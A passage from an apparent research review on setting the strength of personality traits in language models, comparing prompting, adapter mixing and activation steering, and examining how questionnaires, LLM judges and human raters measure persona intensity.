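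The human comments came from many people, and one person giving advice 1,280 times would probably vary less. But the human replies also changed with the subject. The share of them outside the Healer role ranged from 26% in a forum on domestic violence to 93% for posts whose authors the forum had judged to be in the wrong. Gemini, the most varied model, never exceeded 26%.

### Before and after post-training

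If post-training creates the default persona, as the resting-state explanation holds, base models should show less of it. Bhattacharyya and colleagues' results seem to fit, since collapse was much greater in the instruction-tuned models. The distances behind the percentages suggest a different reading:

| Model | Base, two attributes → five | Collapse | Tuned, two attributes → five | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
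| Qwen3-8B | 4.10 → 3.17 | 23% | 7.81 → 3.60 | 54% |
| Qwen-72B | 9.13 → 5.97 | 35% | 14.38 → 5.90 | 59% |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 8.23 → 5.82 | 29% | 14.19 → 6.43 | 55% |

The tuned models' percentages are higher mainly because their simplest personas start further apart. With five attributes, personas in the tuned models are about as far apart as in the base models, or slightly further. Post-training seems to have increased the difference between simple personas, such as a young man and an old woman, and adding attributes then removed most of that increase. The higher percentages therefore aren't evidence that post-training made detailed personas more alike.

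The behavioural results give the claim a little more support. In five of six comparisons, the tuned model matched the pattern of human disagreement less well than its base version did. The correlation fell most in Qwen-72B, from 0.14 to −0.12 on political opinions. In the sixth comparison, the two Llama versions had the same correlation.

Kumar and colleagues followed one open model, Olmo-3-7B, through its training and tested each stage on 1,652 situations. The table compares the base model with the final one:

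| Judge | Healer share | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 26.9% → 74.0% | 3.73 → 2.33 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 4.4% → 37.2% | 2.48 → 3.01 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 5.5% → 40.3% | 2.72 → 3.05 |

All three judges labelled far more replies as Healer after post-training, which fits the idea that post-training creates a supportive assistant. Only one judge's labels showed the replies becoming less varied. The other two had labelled most of the base model's replies as Enabler, so by their labels training replaced one dominant role with a more even mix of two. A model's replies can therefore become more like the assistant's without becoming more like each other. The base model also received a different prompt format, which may explain some of the change.

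### Restoring variety without worse advice

Olmo's advice is uniform even though its activations seem to differ between the situations. Kumar and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activations just before Olmo began to reply. The classifier identified which of three constructive roles suited the situation with 65.4% accuracy, while the replies took that role only 30.8% of the time. For situations that called for a constructive challenge, the figures were 75% and 5%. However, a classifier given only the model's initial encoding of the words reached 59.9% on the three-role task, so much of this information may lie in the wording of the posts.

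Training Olmo to imitate human replies raised its effective number from 2.33 to between 4.08 and 4.40, about the human level, but made its advice worse. Where the human had challenged the writer constructively, 57% to 68% of the imitation models' replies were Doomer replies, which are harsh and offer no way forward. People with experience of giving advice ranked each imitation model above the original only about a quarter of the time. As with MiniMax-M2-Her, a high diversity score didn't mean the model varied its output usefully.

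A two-stage method worked better. In the first stage, Olmo wrote several replies to each situation, some with the help of notes that another model had reconstructed from the human reply. A judge picked the reply whose approach was closest to the human's, and the researchers trained Olmo on these choices. In the second, they used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for better outputs, to improve qualities such as tone, honesty and understanding of the situation. The finished model was given only the situation, without any notes.

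The new model took the target role 40.7% of the time, up from 23.6%. When a judge thought good advice had to question the writer's account, the share of replies that did so constructively rose from 13.5% to 51.0%. When questioning was unnecessary, it rose from 2.0% to 6.4%. In a second study with 159 raters, the new model ranked above the original 56.3% of the time for expected long-term help and 49.5% for what the writer would want to hear in the moment. The raters also thought its advice was slightly more likely to cause harm, by 0.21 points on a seven-point scale, although the LLM judges had scored it as less harmful.

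## Setting trait strength inside the model instead of in the prompt

A developer who has a model's weights can set the strength of a trait without relying on words. One option is to train an adapter, a small set of added weights, and then scale it or mix it with others. Another is to change the strength of activation steering. Both methods can be adjusted continuously, and both have come closer to requested intensities than most prompts. But a numerical setting has no more built-in meaning than the word "slightly". Researchers got the best results by measuring the effect of each setting, and they could do the same for prompts.

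### Mixing adapters from one training run

For their method, Fusian, Chen and Pan trained Qwen3-14B on questions and answers that display one pole of an MBTI axis, and saved the adapter after every training step. Full training pushes a trait to its extreme, so adapters from earlier steps should give weaker versions of it. They tested this by giving the model the MBTI questionnaire with each adapter.

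The trait didn't grow steadily. For Feeling, the adapter from step 3 scored 61% and the one from step 6 scored 51%. The score reached about 96% by step 38 but didn't reach 100% until step 119. Chen and Pan discarded adapters from stretches where the score fluctuated, then picked ten with evenly spaced scores.

A small neural network then learned to mix the ten. Given a requested percentage, it proposes ten weights that are never negative and add up to 1:

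Mixed adapter = w₁ × adapter 1 + w₂ × adapter 2 + … + w₁₀ × adapter 10

The model answers the questionnaire with the mixed adapter, and the network receives a reward that depends on the miss. With percentages apparently written as fractions, so that 70% is 0.7, the formula is:

Reward = e^(−20 × |requested − measured|), plus 0.5 if the miss is below 0.01

A score 10 points from the target earns 0.14, a score 5 points away earns 0.37, and a score within one point earns at least 1.32. Training ran for 20 rounds of 32 targets each, so the network had feedback on 640 requests.

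| Method, all on Qwen3-14B | MAE | Pearson's r |
|---|---|---|
| Fusian | 6.79 | 0.88 |
| Single adapter with the nearest score | 10.18 | 0.69 |
| Scaled personality vector | 11.36 | 0.62 |

The last row shows a method by Sun, Baek and Kim (2025), who multiply the change that training makes to a model's weights by a number chosen by hand. It worked well for Thinking and Feeling, with an r of 0.84 for each, but its r for Intuition was −0.15. So scaling weights can fail on a trait, as prompts can.

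If scores again follow a straight line with even scatter, a request for 80% gives a higher score than a request for 60% about 57% of the time with the paper's best prompt (MAE 14.97, on gpt-5-mini), 68% with the nearest single adapter, and 82% with Fusian.

But Chen and Pan used the same 50 questions per axis to select the adapters, reward the network and measure the final error. The network could have learned which mixture gives 70% on those questions without learning anything that applies to other questions. The scoring makes this easier, because a mixture can hit its target by changing a few borderline answers.

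The paper's only evidence outside the questionnaire is a set of replies to someone who botched a presentation. At 20% Feeling, the model analyses what went wrong. At 50% it mixes sympathy with advice, and at 80% it offers comfort and "a big hug". The progression is convincing, but it comes from a single question, and nobody scored the replies.

Chen and Pan also replaced the network with interpolation between the two adapters whose scores were nearest the target. The MAE rose from 4.95 to 10.02 and r fell from 0.97 to 0.53. The full method's figures match its results for Feeling, the pole where its r was highest. They conclude that the relation between weights and personality is too irregular for simple interpolation. That may be true, but the network also used hundreds of scored attempts at the test, while the interpolation used only the scores from the first stage.

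### Reading a strength off a measured curve

*Persona Dosing* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by calibrating on one set of questions and testing on another. Its method, PersonaDose, adds a small trained network, called the controller, to one layer of an otherwise unchanged model. The controller takes a written description of a trait and shifts the model's activations in three steps. A single number, the strength, sets the size of the shift.

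The controller's training data consisted mostly of answers that the same model had written under persona prompts, keeping only those that an LLM judge scored at 50 or more out of 100 for the trait. The data contained no target intensities, so the researchers calibrated the scale after training. They ran the model at 13 strengths from 0 to 3, with ten answers to each of ten questions, and the judge scored the answers. They then fitted a curve that never falls as strength increases, with straight lines between the measured points. To set a requested score, they use the smallest strength at which the curve reaches it. For example, if strengths of 1.00 and 1.25 had scored 40 and 50, a request for 46 would use a strength of 1.15.

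The researchers then fixed the chosen strengths and tested them on ten new questions. These are the results for sycophancy, meaning flattery and eager agreement, in Qwen3-8B:

| Requested score | Strength | Score on new questions | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.40 | 12.9 | 7.1 |
| 40 | 1.11 | 37.1 | 2.9 |
| 60 | 1.49 | 56.3 | 3.8 |
| 80 | 2.20 | 80.5 | 0.5 |

The average error is 3.6 points, compared with 20 for a model that always scored 50. Moving the target from 20 to 40 takes an increase in strength of 0.71, while moving it from 40 to 60 takes only 0.37. A developer who assumed that equal increases in strength produce equal changes in behaviour would have missed the middle targets.

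Across seven traits and four targets each, the results were:

| Model | Targets within reach | Average error on those | Strength for a sycophancy of 40 | Score it gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22 of 28 | 6.1 | 0.38 | 27.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20 of 28 | 6.2 | 1.11 | 37.1 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 14 of 28 | 4.7 | 0.30 | 33.0 |

Qwen needed almost four times the strength Gemma did to reach the same target. The right strength also changes when the controller changes. After Jin and colleagues trained Qwen's controller further, the strength needed for a sycophancy of 60 fell from 1.49 to 0.87, so they measured the curve again.

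The scores also followed the order of the requests for targets within reach. These targets form 36 neighbouring pairs, such as 40 and 60 for the same trait and model, and in all 36 the higher request gave the higher average score. Some gaps were small, though. For hallucination (confidently inventing facts) in Qwen, requests for 60 and 80 gave 55.6 and 61.3.

The errors exclude targets that the calibration curve didn't reach, which were half of all targets in Gemma. Many of these were below the model's score before steering. PersonaDose can only add a trait, so it can't bring a model that already scores 70 for optimism down to 40. Each model could reach only one of the four optimism targets. Gemma could reach none for hallucination, apparently because it scored above 80 before any steering. The default persona therefore limits this method too, at least until someone tests negative strengths.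 At the high end, none of the three models could initially reach 80 for evil, although Qwen did after the extra training.

Jin and colleagues didn't compare PersonaDose with a prompt in the main experiments or the appendices. Their baselines are other ways of changing activations. One of these, contrastive activation addition, adds the difference between a model's average activations when it shows a trait and when it shows the opposite. They calibrated this method the same way on Qwen for three traits. It reached 9 of 12 targets with an average error of 8.2 points, while the further-trained PersonaDose controller reached 11 with an average error of 6.2.

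Those two errors were measured on different targets. On 17 targets that both methods reached in Llama, three other LLM judges found no significant difference in accuracy, although they rated PersonaDose's answers 12 to 16 points more coherent. Much of the accuracy therefore seems to come from the calibration rather than the controller. This makes it more plausible that calibration would also help prompts.

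### Moderate averages and extreme answers

Each PersonaDose score is an average over 100 answers. Jin and colleagues published some single answers with their scores, and these are much less orderly:

| Requested score | Sycophancy, Qwen | Sycophancy, Llama | Hallucination, Llama | Humour, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0 | 14.6 | 0.7 | 19.2 |
| 40 | 26.6 | 83.4 | 0.0 | 83.8 |
| 60 | 78.4 | 85.9 | 29.7 | 69.4 |
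| 80 | 84.0 | 84.3 | 99.8 | 88.3 |

Only 3 of the 16 scores lie between 20 and 70. The researchers chose these examples for readability, not at random, but the scores suggest that a moderate average can come from a mix of weak and strong answers.

That is to be expected for hallucination. One question was about a Leonardo da Vinci painting that never existed. Llama's answers at 20 and 40 denied that it existed, while its answer at 80 gave invented dimensions for it, and there isn't much in between. But a tutor with humour set to 40 should probably make mild jokes in most answers rather than perform a comic routine in four out of ten. An accurate average may be enough for someone simulating a population, but a user who talks to one persona will notice the individual answers.

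### Several sliders at once

Most personas need more than one trait, and Serapio-García and colleagues found that prompts controlled each trait less well when they set all of the Big Five at once. Steering has the same problem. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues, 2026) gives each trait a slider, a multiplier on a direction in the activations. If researchers fit each direction separately, moving the first slider changes the activations that the next direction was fitted to. Hoppe and colleagues therefore fitted the directions one after another, each on a mixture of normal activations and activations already shifted by earlier sliders.

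They tested this on Llama-3-8B with a persona meant to be more extraverted, more neurotic and less agreeable. Trait scores run from 1 to 5. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a language model, and garbled text usually has high perplexity.

| | Extraversion | Neuroticism | Agreeableness | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 3.50 | 2.88 | 4.00 | 9.95 |
| Directions fitted separately | 3.62 | 3.10 | 3.61 | 27.16 |
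| Directions fitted in sequence | 4.20 | 4.10 | 2.62 | 14.54 |

Fitting in sequence moved all three traits much further and did less damage to the text. Neuroticism, which is hard to raise with many prompts, went up by 1.2 points. But Hoppe and colleagues specified only which way each trait should move and tuned the sliders for the largest effect, so the test doesn't show whether the sliders could produce a chosen combination of moderate levels. When they moved one slider at a time, scores rose steadily with its setting. They mainly compared the sliders with fine-tuning on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and didn't compare them with a prompt.

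### Direct comparisons with prompting

*Psychological Steering in LLMs* (Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues, 2025) compares prompting, steering and fine-tuning in tests of emotions and Big Five traits on four models. Its abstract describes prompting as "consistently effective but limited in intensity control" and steering as offering finer control. The detailed results support the first half of that summary better than the second.

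The evidence for limited control comes mainly from the emotion tests. The table gives the share of Llama-3.1-8B's open-ended answers that an LLM judge labelled with the requested emotion. All three prompts included five example statements and differed in their opening words:

| Degree requested | "Pretend that you are…" | "Simulate the language and tone of…" | "Act as if you are…" |
|---|---|---|---|
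| Very low | 76.6% | 24.4% | 70.7% |
| Low | 80.7% | 66.0% | 81.4% |
| No degree word | 84.6% | 84.6% | 86.7% |
| High | 88.1% | 85.5% | 88.7% |
| Very high | 86.9% | 86.1% | 87.9% |

The first prompt covers a range of about 12 points and the second about 62, so the amount of control depends heavily on the wording. The measure is also a poor guide to intensity, because a judge should label even a mildly angry answer as angry. Similar percentages therefore don't show that the answers were equally intense.

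In a better test, human raters compared pairs of answers directly and picked the more emotional one. Their choices matched the intended order more consistently when the answers differed in steering strength than when they differed in how much emotion the prompt asked for. But the raters also wrote the paper, and the steps between levels weren't equivalent. The steering strengths were 2, 3.5 and 5, while the prompts asked for low, high and very high emotion, so two of the three prompt levels were close together.

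For personality, prompts did better, scoring ahead of fine-tuning and steering on a Big Five questionnaire. Banayeeanzade and colleagues also varied the requested level of extraversion from very low to very high and measured the results with that questionnaire, descriptions of everyday situations and essays. With all three methods, higher requested levels produced higher results. Calibration needs this consistent ordering, but the charts don't print values, so it isn't clear how far apart the levels were.

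Steering also had drawbacks that the prompts mostly avoided. In Llama-3.1-70B, raising the steering strength from 3 to 9 increased the share of answers with the right emotion from 39% to 92%, but fluency fell from 4.3 to 2.5 out of 5. A prompt asking for high emotion reached 90% with a fluency of 3.8. The useful strengths also differed between models, from 3 to 9 in Llama-3.1-70B, 20 to 40 in Qwen3-4B, and 1,000 to 1,800 in Gemma-3-4B.

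Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026), in *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, argue that steering had lost to prompting because earlier searches tried too few strengths. They set a unit of strength for each layer, equal to half the distance between the average activations for a trait and for its opposite, and increased the strength until the text lost fluency. In answers to everyday situations, steering beat P², the prompt that describes a person with the trait, in 11 of 14 models, by 3.6% to 16.4%. Combining the two worked better than either alone in 13 of the 14.

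Blas and colleagues searched for the best steering layer and strength for every trait but didn't search over prompt wordings, so the comparison was uneven. Steering's advantage also depended on the model. On a scale up to 10 that rewards both raising and lowering traits, steering scored 9.1 and P² 8.6 in Qwen3-14B, but in Gemma-3-27B steering scored 7.5 and P² 9.0.

These scores measure the strongest effect a method can produce, not whether it can produce an intermediate score such as 60. Across ten equally spaced strengths between zero and the best one, a straight line explained at least 85% of the variation in the trait score in 89% of cases. When the response is that close to linear, a few measurements may be enough to calibrate it. Calibrating one trait wouldn't keep the others constant, though, because they changed too. In Gemma-3-12B, their correlation with the steered trait averaged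 about 0.7 in absolute value.

Stronger steering often increases a trait only up to a point. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama-3.1-8B towards 50 behaviours and found that expression generally peaked at low or moderate strengths and then declined. The same score can therefore occur at two strengths, one on each side of the peak, and the higher strength gives worse text. Jin and colleagues' rule of taking the smallest strength that reaches the target should avoid the higher one.

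Bas and Novak also found that steering and prompting scored nearly the same for personality traits, averaging 90.8 and 87.9 out of 100. For public figures such as Marie Curie, steering scored 51.4 and prompting 89.1. They suggest that steering can strengthen a disposition but can't supply the knowledge needed to play a particular person. A persona with a name and a life story would therefore still need a prompt, even if steering set its traits. Across all behaviours, steering cut the answers' coherence from about 88 to 49, though this average may include steering strengths well above the useful range.

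### Calibrating a prompt in the same way

The most accurate internal methods were calibrated with data, and these prompts were not. Chen and Pan's network had 640 scored attempts to draw on, while their prompts simply asked for "70%" to get a score of 70. A fairer comparison would calibrate the prompts too. The developer would ask for 0%, 10%, 20% and so on, measure the average score for each, fit a curve, and use it to find which number to write to get a 70.

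Phi4's high correlations (0.94 to 0.99) but large error (28.6 points) in Cho and Cheong's tests suggest how much this could help. If the underlying relation was linear, and the score rose by at most 10 points for each 10-point increase in the request, correcting for that relation would leave an average error of at most about 4 to 9 points. PersonaDose's errors of 4.7 to 6.2 points are in the same range.

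Like PersonaDose's figures, the estimate covers only targets within the range of scores that the prompt can produce. It is more generous than those figures because it uses the same questionnaire throughout and holds the other four traits at 50.

Calibration could also help in some cases where asking for more of a trait produces less of it, as happened with Qwen3-14B for extraversion with one prompt. If that pattern is stable, a developer can get more extraversion by writing a smaller number. A calibration curve would not help if the pattern came from chance, because it would not appear in a second set of measurements.

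Words of degree are harder to calibrate than numbers because there are fewer of them. In their emotion tests on Llama-3.1-8B, Banayeeanzade and colleagues tried 25 combinations of prompt and degree, and none gave a result between 24.4% and 59.6%. A developer aiming for 40% would miss by more than 15 points even with the closest of these. More phrases might fill the gap, if the developer tests them on the model first, as Zhou and colleagues did.

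A prompt can specify any number, but the model may not respond to small changes in it. Steering strength, by contrast, is continuous, so a strength of 1.49 changes the activations more than 1.48 does. "60% extraverted" is ambiguous because it has no defined scale. Calibration would supply one, but it can't create levels that the model doesn't distinguish. If requests for 60 and 80 produce the same answers, getting a stronger trait requires a number above 80 or a different prompt.

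To settle the question, researchers would have to calibrate a prompt and a steering method on the same model, with the same judge and questions, and compare their errors on targets that both can reach. They would also have to score each answer separately, because either method could match a target on average by alternating between extremes. Blas and colleagues' combined method, in which the prompt supplies the character and steering adjusts its strength, is also worth including in the test.

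Many developers can't use steering or adapter mixing, because both require access to the model's internals, which companies that offer a model only as an online service don't normally provide. These developers can still calibrate a prompt, which requires only the model's answers, but they would have to repeat the measurements whenever the company updates the model.

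## Questionnaire answers compared with written behaviour

The studies of graded prompts disagree partly because they measure different things. Most of the near-perfect correlations come from questionnaires on which the model rates itself, and the results are worse when a separate judge rates the model's writing. In Cho and Cheong's tests, for example, Big5-Scaler's prompts mostly moved questionnaire scores steadily, but LLM judges who read the dialogues and chose from three answers were right less than half the time. The difference in measures can't explain every disagreement, since Chen and Pan found poor control with a questionnaire too. Still, it is unclear how well self-ratings predict a persona's other behaviour.

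### Self-ratings and choices in tasks

*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared questionnaire answers with behaviour in 12 models, from Qwen2.5 1.5B to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model filled in the Big Five Inventory and a questionnaire on self-regulation (self-control and persistence towards goals), then did tasks adapted from psychology. In a card game, it was told that a bad card would cost points and end the game, then chose how many of 32 face-down cards to turn over. In a test of sycophancy, it answered yes or no to a moral dilemma, then was given the dilemma again with a user arguing for the opposite answer. Other tasks measured stereotyped associations and whether the model's confidence matched its accuracy.

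Every model took each test 27 times, with different neutral prompts and amounts of randomness. About 24% of the links between a self-rated trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% went in the direction that research on people would predict, compared with 50% expected by chance. Counting all links, significant or not, 82% went in the predicted direction for Qwen3-235B, the largest Qwen model. It was the only one of the 12 models clearly above chance.

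None of the models had an assigned persona in this part, so their trait scores varied little between runs. Small fluctuations in self-rated extraversion would probably predict behaviour poorly in people too.

In the next experiment, which is more relevant to prompting, Han and colleagues used three styles of prompt to give the models an agreeable or a self-regulated persona. They then calculated how well each score predicted whether a model had been given the persona prompt. The table converts their coefficients into odds ratios, which are the factors by which the odds of a persona prompt are multiplied when a score rises by one standard deviation. A ratio of 1 means that the score doesn't help predict whether the prompt was present.

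| Persona | Self-rating on the same trait | Behaviour in the task |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeable | 37 to 81 | 0.95 to 1.38 (sycophancy) |
| Self-regulated | 9 to 18 | 0.87 to 1.22 (card game) |

The prompts changed the self-ratings greatly but barely affected the choices. However, these tasks leave little room for a persona to show. The card game's instructions are to maximize points and reply with only a number, so any sensible character might do the same calculation. An agreeable person can also be kind to someone without giving up a moral judgment. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the personas would be invisible in ordinary writing. It also didn't test intermediate levels of intensity.

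Another possible objection is that questionnaires written for people contain the wrong questions for models. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 new items about things that assistants do, such as adding unrequested disclaimers. The models' answers grouped into five traits, including verbosity and guardedness, and 151 people rated samples of the models' open-ended answers on the same traits. The average correlation between self-ratings and human ratings was 0.09. For instance, Claude Opus 4.6's self-rating for guardedness was far below the average for the models, while its human rating was slightly above average. Verbosity had the highest correlation, at 0.40, but even that could be chance with only 25 models. The human ratings were noisy, but Contreras estimates that they would still have allowed correlations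 of 0.55 to 0.78. These models, too, had no assigned persona.

### Statements that stay put

A trait score can also hide how a model answered individual statements. *Evaluating LLM Alignment under Big Five Personality Prompting* (Kao and Volkova, 2026) tested six small models with one-line prompts such as "You have Low Extraversion". For each trait and level, every model answered a 50-statement questionnaire 100 times. Prompts for a high level worked well, with scores from 3.86 to 5.00 out of 5, but prompts for a low level produced scores anywhere from 1.00 to 3.83.

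In five of the six models, the statement that most often went wrong for low agreeableness was "Insult people". The table shows how often each of them stayed neutral or denied it:

| Model | Score when asked for low agreeableness | Neutral or denied "Insult people" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1.21 | 1% |
| Gemma 2 | 1.33 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 2.14 | 95% |
| Mistral NeMo | 2.16 | 77% |
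| Claude 3 Haiku | 3.39 | 99% |

Gemma's result is the most striking because Gemma described a persona with almost no agreeableness that still doesn't insult people. A neutral answer or a denial on the statement about insulting people adds at least 3 points, so the other nine statements must have averaged 1.14 or less. A middling score could arise in the same way, if some answers shifted all the way and others didn't shift at all.

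Kao and Volkova conclude that models often default to socially desirable answers. The refusal to insult people fits that conclusion well. The results for low openness support it less clearly, because the statement that each of the six models did worst on was about ability, such as "Have a rich vocabulary" or "Am quick to understand things". A person with conventional tastes can have a large vocabulary, so the questionnaire may be part of the problem. The models may also have been describing their own abilities instead of the persona's.

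### Agreement with whatever the statement says

The broadest criticism comes from Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*. They gave 56 models a 300-statement Big Five questionnaire and 24 measures of risk preference, including gambling tasks. Their method compares each model's answers to forward statements, such as "I worry about things" for neuroticism, with its answers to reversed ones, such as "I keep my cool". On a scale from 1 to 5, using the raw answers:

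Trait = 3 + (average on forward statements − average on reversed statements) / 2

Response bias = (average on forward statements + average on reversed statements) / 2 − 3

A model that averages 4.0 on the forward statements and 3.6 on the reversed ones has a trait score of 3.2 and a bias of 0.8, because it mostly agrees with both kinds of statement.

Meyer and colleagues report that response bias accounts for 81–90% of the differences between models on the Big Five, compared with 9–16% of the differences between people. More capable models have less of this bias but still have some. They also find that how consistent a model's answers look depends almost entirely on how many items are reversed (r = −0.95 across the 29 measures). Tests with few or no reversed items seem highly reliable, but that reliability vanishes on balanced tests. The forward and reversed items also give the same model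 different profiles, so a researcher could manufacture a profile by choosing the items.

These models were also in their default state, and the criticism applies to some prompted personas more than others. In the 300-statement questionnaire, between 40% and 60% of the statements for each trait are scored in reverse, so a model that gave the same answer to all of them would score between 2.6 and 3.4, whichever answer it chose. Serapio-García and colleagues used the same questionnaire, and Flan-PaLM 540B's medians for conscientiousness covered almost the whole scale, which agreeing with every statement can't produce. Mistral 7B Instruct's medians for extraversion moved by less than a point, so a change in response bias could explain part of the prompts' apparent control over it.

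### The case for questionnaires

Defenders reply that the tests' reliability and validity can be checked, and that larger models do better on the checks. In Serapio-García and colleagues' experiments, scores on two Big Five questionnaires agreed closely for the most capable models and hardly at all for the weakest. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) reports that nine models, tested repeatedly with seven questionnaires in two languages, had stable profiles that differed from model to model. It concludes that the profiles are "neither arbitrary prompt artefacts nor prompt invariant".

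Stability is a weak defence of questionnaires, though, because Meyer and colleagues found that a model's response bias is also stable, at least within one type of test. Contreras's questionnaire passed the usual reliability checks, but its scores were almost unrelated to how people saw the models.

The questionnaires would be easier to defend if their scores predicted behaviour, but the evidence for this is mixed. Zierahn and colleagues list studies in which prompted personality affected essays, moral choices and risk-taking, and others in which self-rated traits failed to predict honesty, bias or the quality of a conversation. The questionnaires are good evidence that a prompt can change how a capable model describes its persona. Researchers still have to measure separately whether a reader would notice the requested level of a trait in the model's writing.

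### The same prompt in different roles

Even in written dialogue, the expressed intensity depends on more than the trait prompt. Nagao, Terao and colleagues (2026), in *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models*, had GPT-5.2 talk with another agent as a chat partner, a salesperson or a customer. The prompt requested a high level of one Big Five trait or mentioned none, and asked for an emotional style, a rational style or no particular style. That made 1,080 dialogues in English and as many in Japanese. Gemini 2.5 Flash then scored the traits from 1 to 5. The table gives the estimated share of the variation in the English scores that each part of the prompt explains:

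| Trait | Trait prompt | Role | Style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 31% | 25% | 4% |
| Conscientiousness | 7% | 9% | 41% |
| Extraversion | 21% | 19% | 27% |
| Agreeableness | 12% | 7% | 40% |
| Neuroticism | 68% | 8% | 5% |

Style affected conscientiousness about six times as much as the request for high conscientiousness did. A developer who measured what "70% conscientious" produces in casual chat therefore couldn't assume the same result from a rational salesperson persona. The trait prompt may have mattered little for agreeableness because the default persona is already agreeable.

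Nagao and colleagues requested only high levels, so they didn't test whether role and style also blur the difference between "slightly" and "very". Their scale might have hidden such differences anyway. As a chat partner, the neurotic persona received the maximum score in every English dialogue, so a stronger one could not have scored higher.

### Language models as judges

An LLM judge avoids the problems of self-rating, but it can distort intensity in its own ways. Nagao and colleagues compared two judges, whose scores correlated at 0.90 for neuroticism but only 0.50 for agreeableness. They didn't compare either judge with human readers, and they say that agreement between two judges can't replace that comparison.

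When researchers have compared a model judge's scores with human ratings, the results often look good. In *PERSONA* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini's trait scores correlated at 0.91 on average with those of three human experts. But as with questionnaires, a high correlation over a wide range of answers is weak evidence that the judge can tell neighbouring levels apart. Other checks were even easier to pass. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) asked people to compare pairs in which the judge had scored one text below 20 and the other above 70. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* used its judge only to sort answers into three coarse groups, and the judge kept 82% of the answers in which people saw the requested trait.

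Finer distinctions between personalities are harder to judge. In *Do LLMs Understand Personality?*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked judges, including GPT-5.4, how well a reply fitted a personality profile. On a strict measure of accuracy, GPT-5.4 scored 97% when the wrong profile was the direct opposite, but 45–47% when it involved a different trait, such as high extraversion instead of high agreeableness. Some of those errors may be reasonable, since a warm, lively reply fits both profiles. Two neighbouring levels of one trait would probably be at least as hard to tell apart, though the paper didn't test this.

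Research on essay marking suggests that model judges can also avoid extreme marks and differ in harshness. In *MAGIC* (2025), a Gemma 3 model gave marks close to the average while people used the whole scale. A judge that does this would make a persona's range look compressed even if the model had expressed every level correctly. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) compared 12 judges on the same Portuguese essays and found that the harshest and most lenient differed by 219 points out of 1,000. Updating a judge to a newer version changed its marks by up to 133 points. Asking the same judge several times made its marks more stable but no more accurate. Having a judge compare two texts directly avoids most of the problem with harshness, because the harshness affects both texts.

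LLM judges can also respond to the wrong feature. In Contreras's study, the judges' verbosity ratings correlated at 0.87 with word count, while people's ratings correlated at 0.44. For responsiveness, which covers adapting to the user and engaging with the request, the models' self-ratings correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's. With 25 models, this difference is only suggestive. If it replicates, a questionnaire and an LLM judge could agree about a persona's intensity and both be wrong about how people perceive it.

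### A fair test of intensity

*FATE-5* (Cho, Kim and Cheong, 2026) comes closest to a fair test. Two agents with random Big Five profiles talk for ten turns on a topic chosen to bring out one trait, and a rater picks the agent that shows more of it. Guessing would be right half the time, compared with a third of the time in Cho and Cheong's earlier test. With Big5-Scaler prompts, LLM judges were right 64% of the time for Llama-3-8B, 65% for Gemma-2-9B and 51% for OLMo-2-13B. Human raters, who read only Llama dialogues, were right 73% of the time.

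Steering's lead over prompting depended on who rated the dialogues. The LLM judges recognized the traits of steered Llama agents 77% of the time, almost 14 points more than for prompted agents. With human raters, the lead shrank to 5 points, which is within the margin of error for 50 dialogues. People also rated the prompted dialogues as more natural (74 out of 100, compared with 20 for the steered ones).

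However, random profiles are usually far apart, and the two agents differed by 33 points on average if the scores were spread evenly from 0 to 100. If the visible difference grows in proportion to the requested one, 73% accuracy overall would mean about 66% for agents 20 points apart and 58% for agents 10 points apart. Nobody has checked these estimates with real pairs.

To test whether readers can tell neighbouring intensity levels apart, researchers would have a model write freely at every level, in several roles, with prompts that differ only in the requested intensity. Human raters, not told which level was requested, would read two texts from neighbouring levels and choose the one that shows more of the trait. Some pairs should come from the same level, to show how often raters see a difthat nobody requested, and others should include the default persona. Telling 60% accuracy from guessing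 takes about 200 independent pairs of texts for each pair of neighbouring levels, so a nine-level scale, which has eight such pairs, would need about 1,600.

The resulting order would show which levels readers can tell apart, but not whether a prompt asking for level 60 produces text at that level. To test that, raters would need to place each text on a scale defined by examples of each level. An LLM judge could do some of the rating once it had matched the human raters on neighbouring levels as well as on the extremes.

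## How results differ by model size, training and prompt style

Studies of graded prompts rarely use the same model, wording or measure, so their results are hard to rank. The table compares the main studies, including *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (Fitz, Romero and colleagues, 2025), which requested low, medium and high levels of each Big Five trait, and *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models* (Miehling, Desmond and colleagues, 2024), which gave models a growing list of principles to live by.

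| Study | Models | Prompt style | Levels | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serapio-García and colleagues | 12 models, from Mistral 7B to GPT-4o | Adjectives with adverbs | 9 | Questionnaire | Average rho of 0.80 or more in 11 models |
| Serapio-García and colleagues | Four of the same models | The same | 9 | Personality estimated from posts | Average rho of 0.68 to 0.82 |
| Cho and Cheong | Llama3-8B, Phi4-14B, Mistral-25B | Scores out of 10 to 100 | 10 or 11 | Questionnaires | r above 0.85 in 74 of 90 cases, but errors of about 30 points |
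| *SAC* | GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Number with adjectives | 3 | Behavioural questions | Scores rose, perhaps through copying |
| Chen and Pan | gpt-5-mini, Qwen3-14B | Percentage in a persona prompt | Not stated | MBTI questionnaire | Average r of 0.04 to 0.35 |
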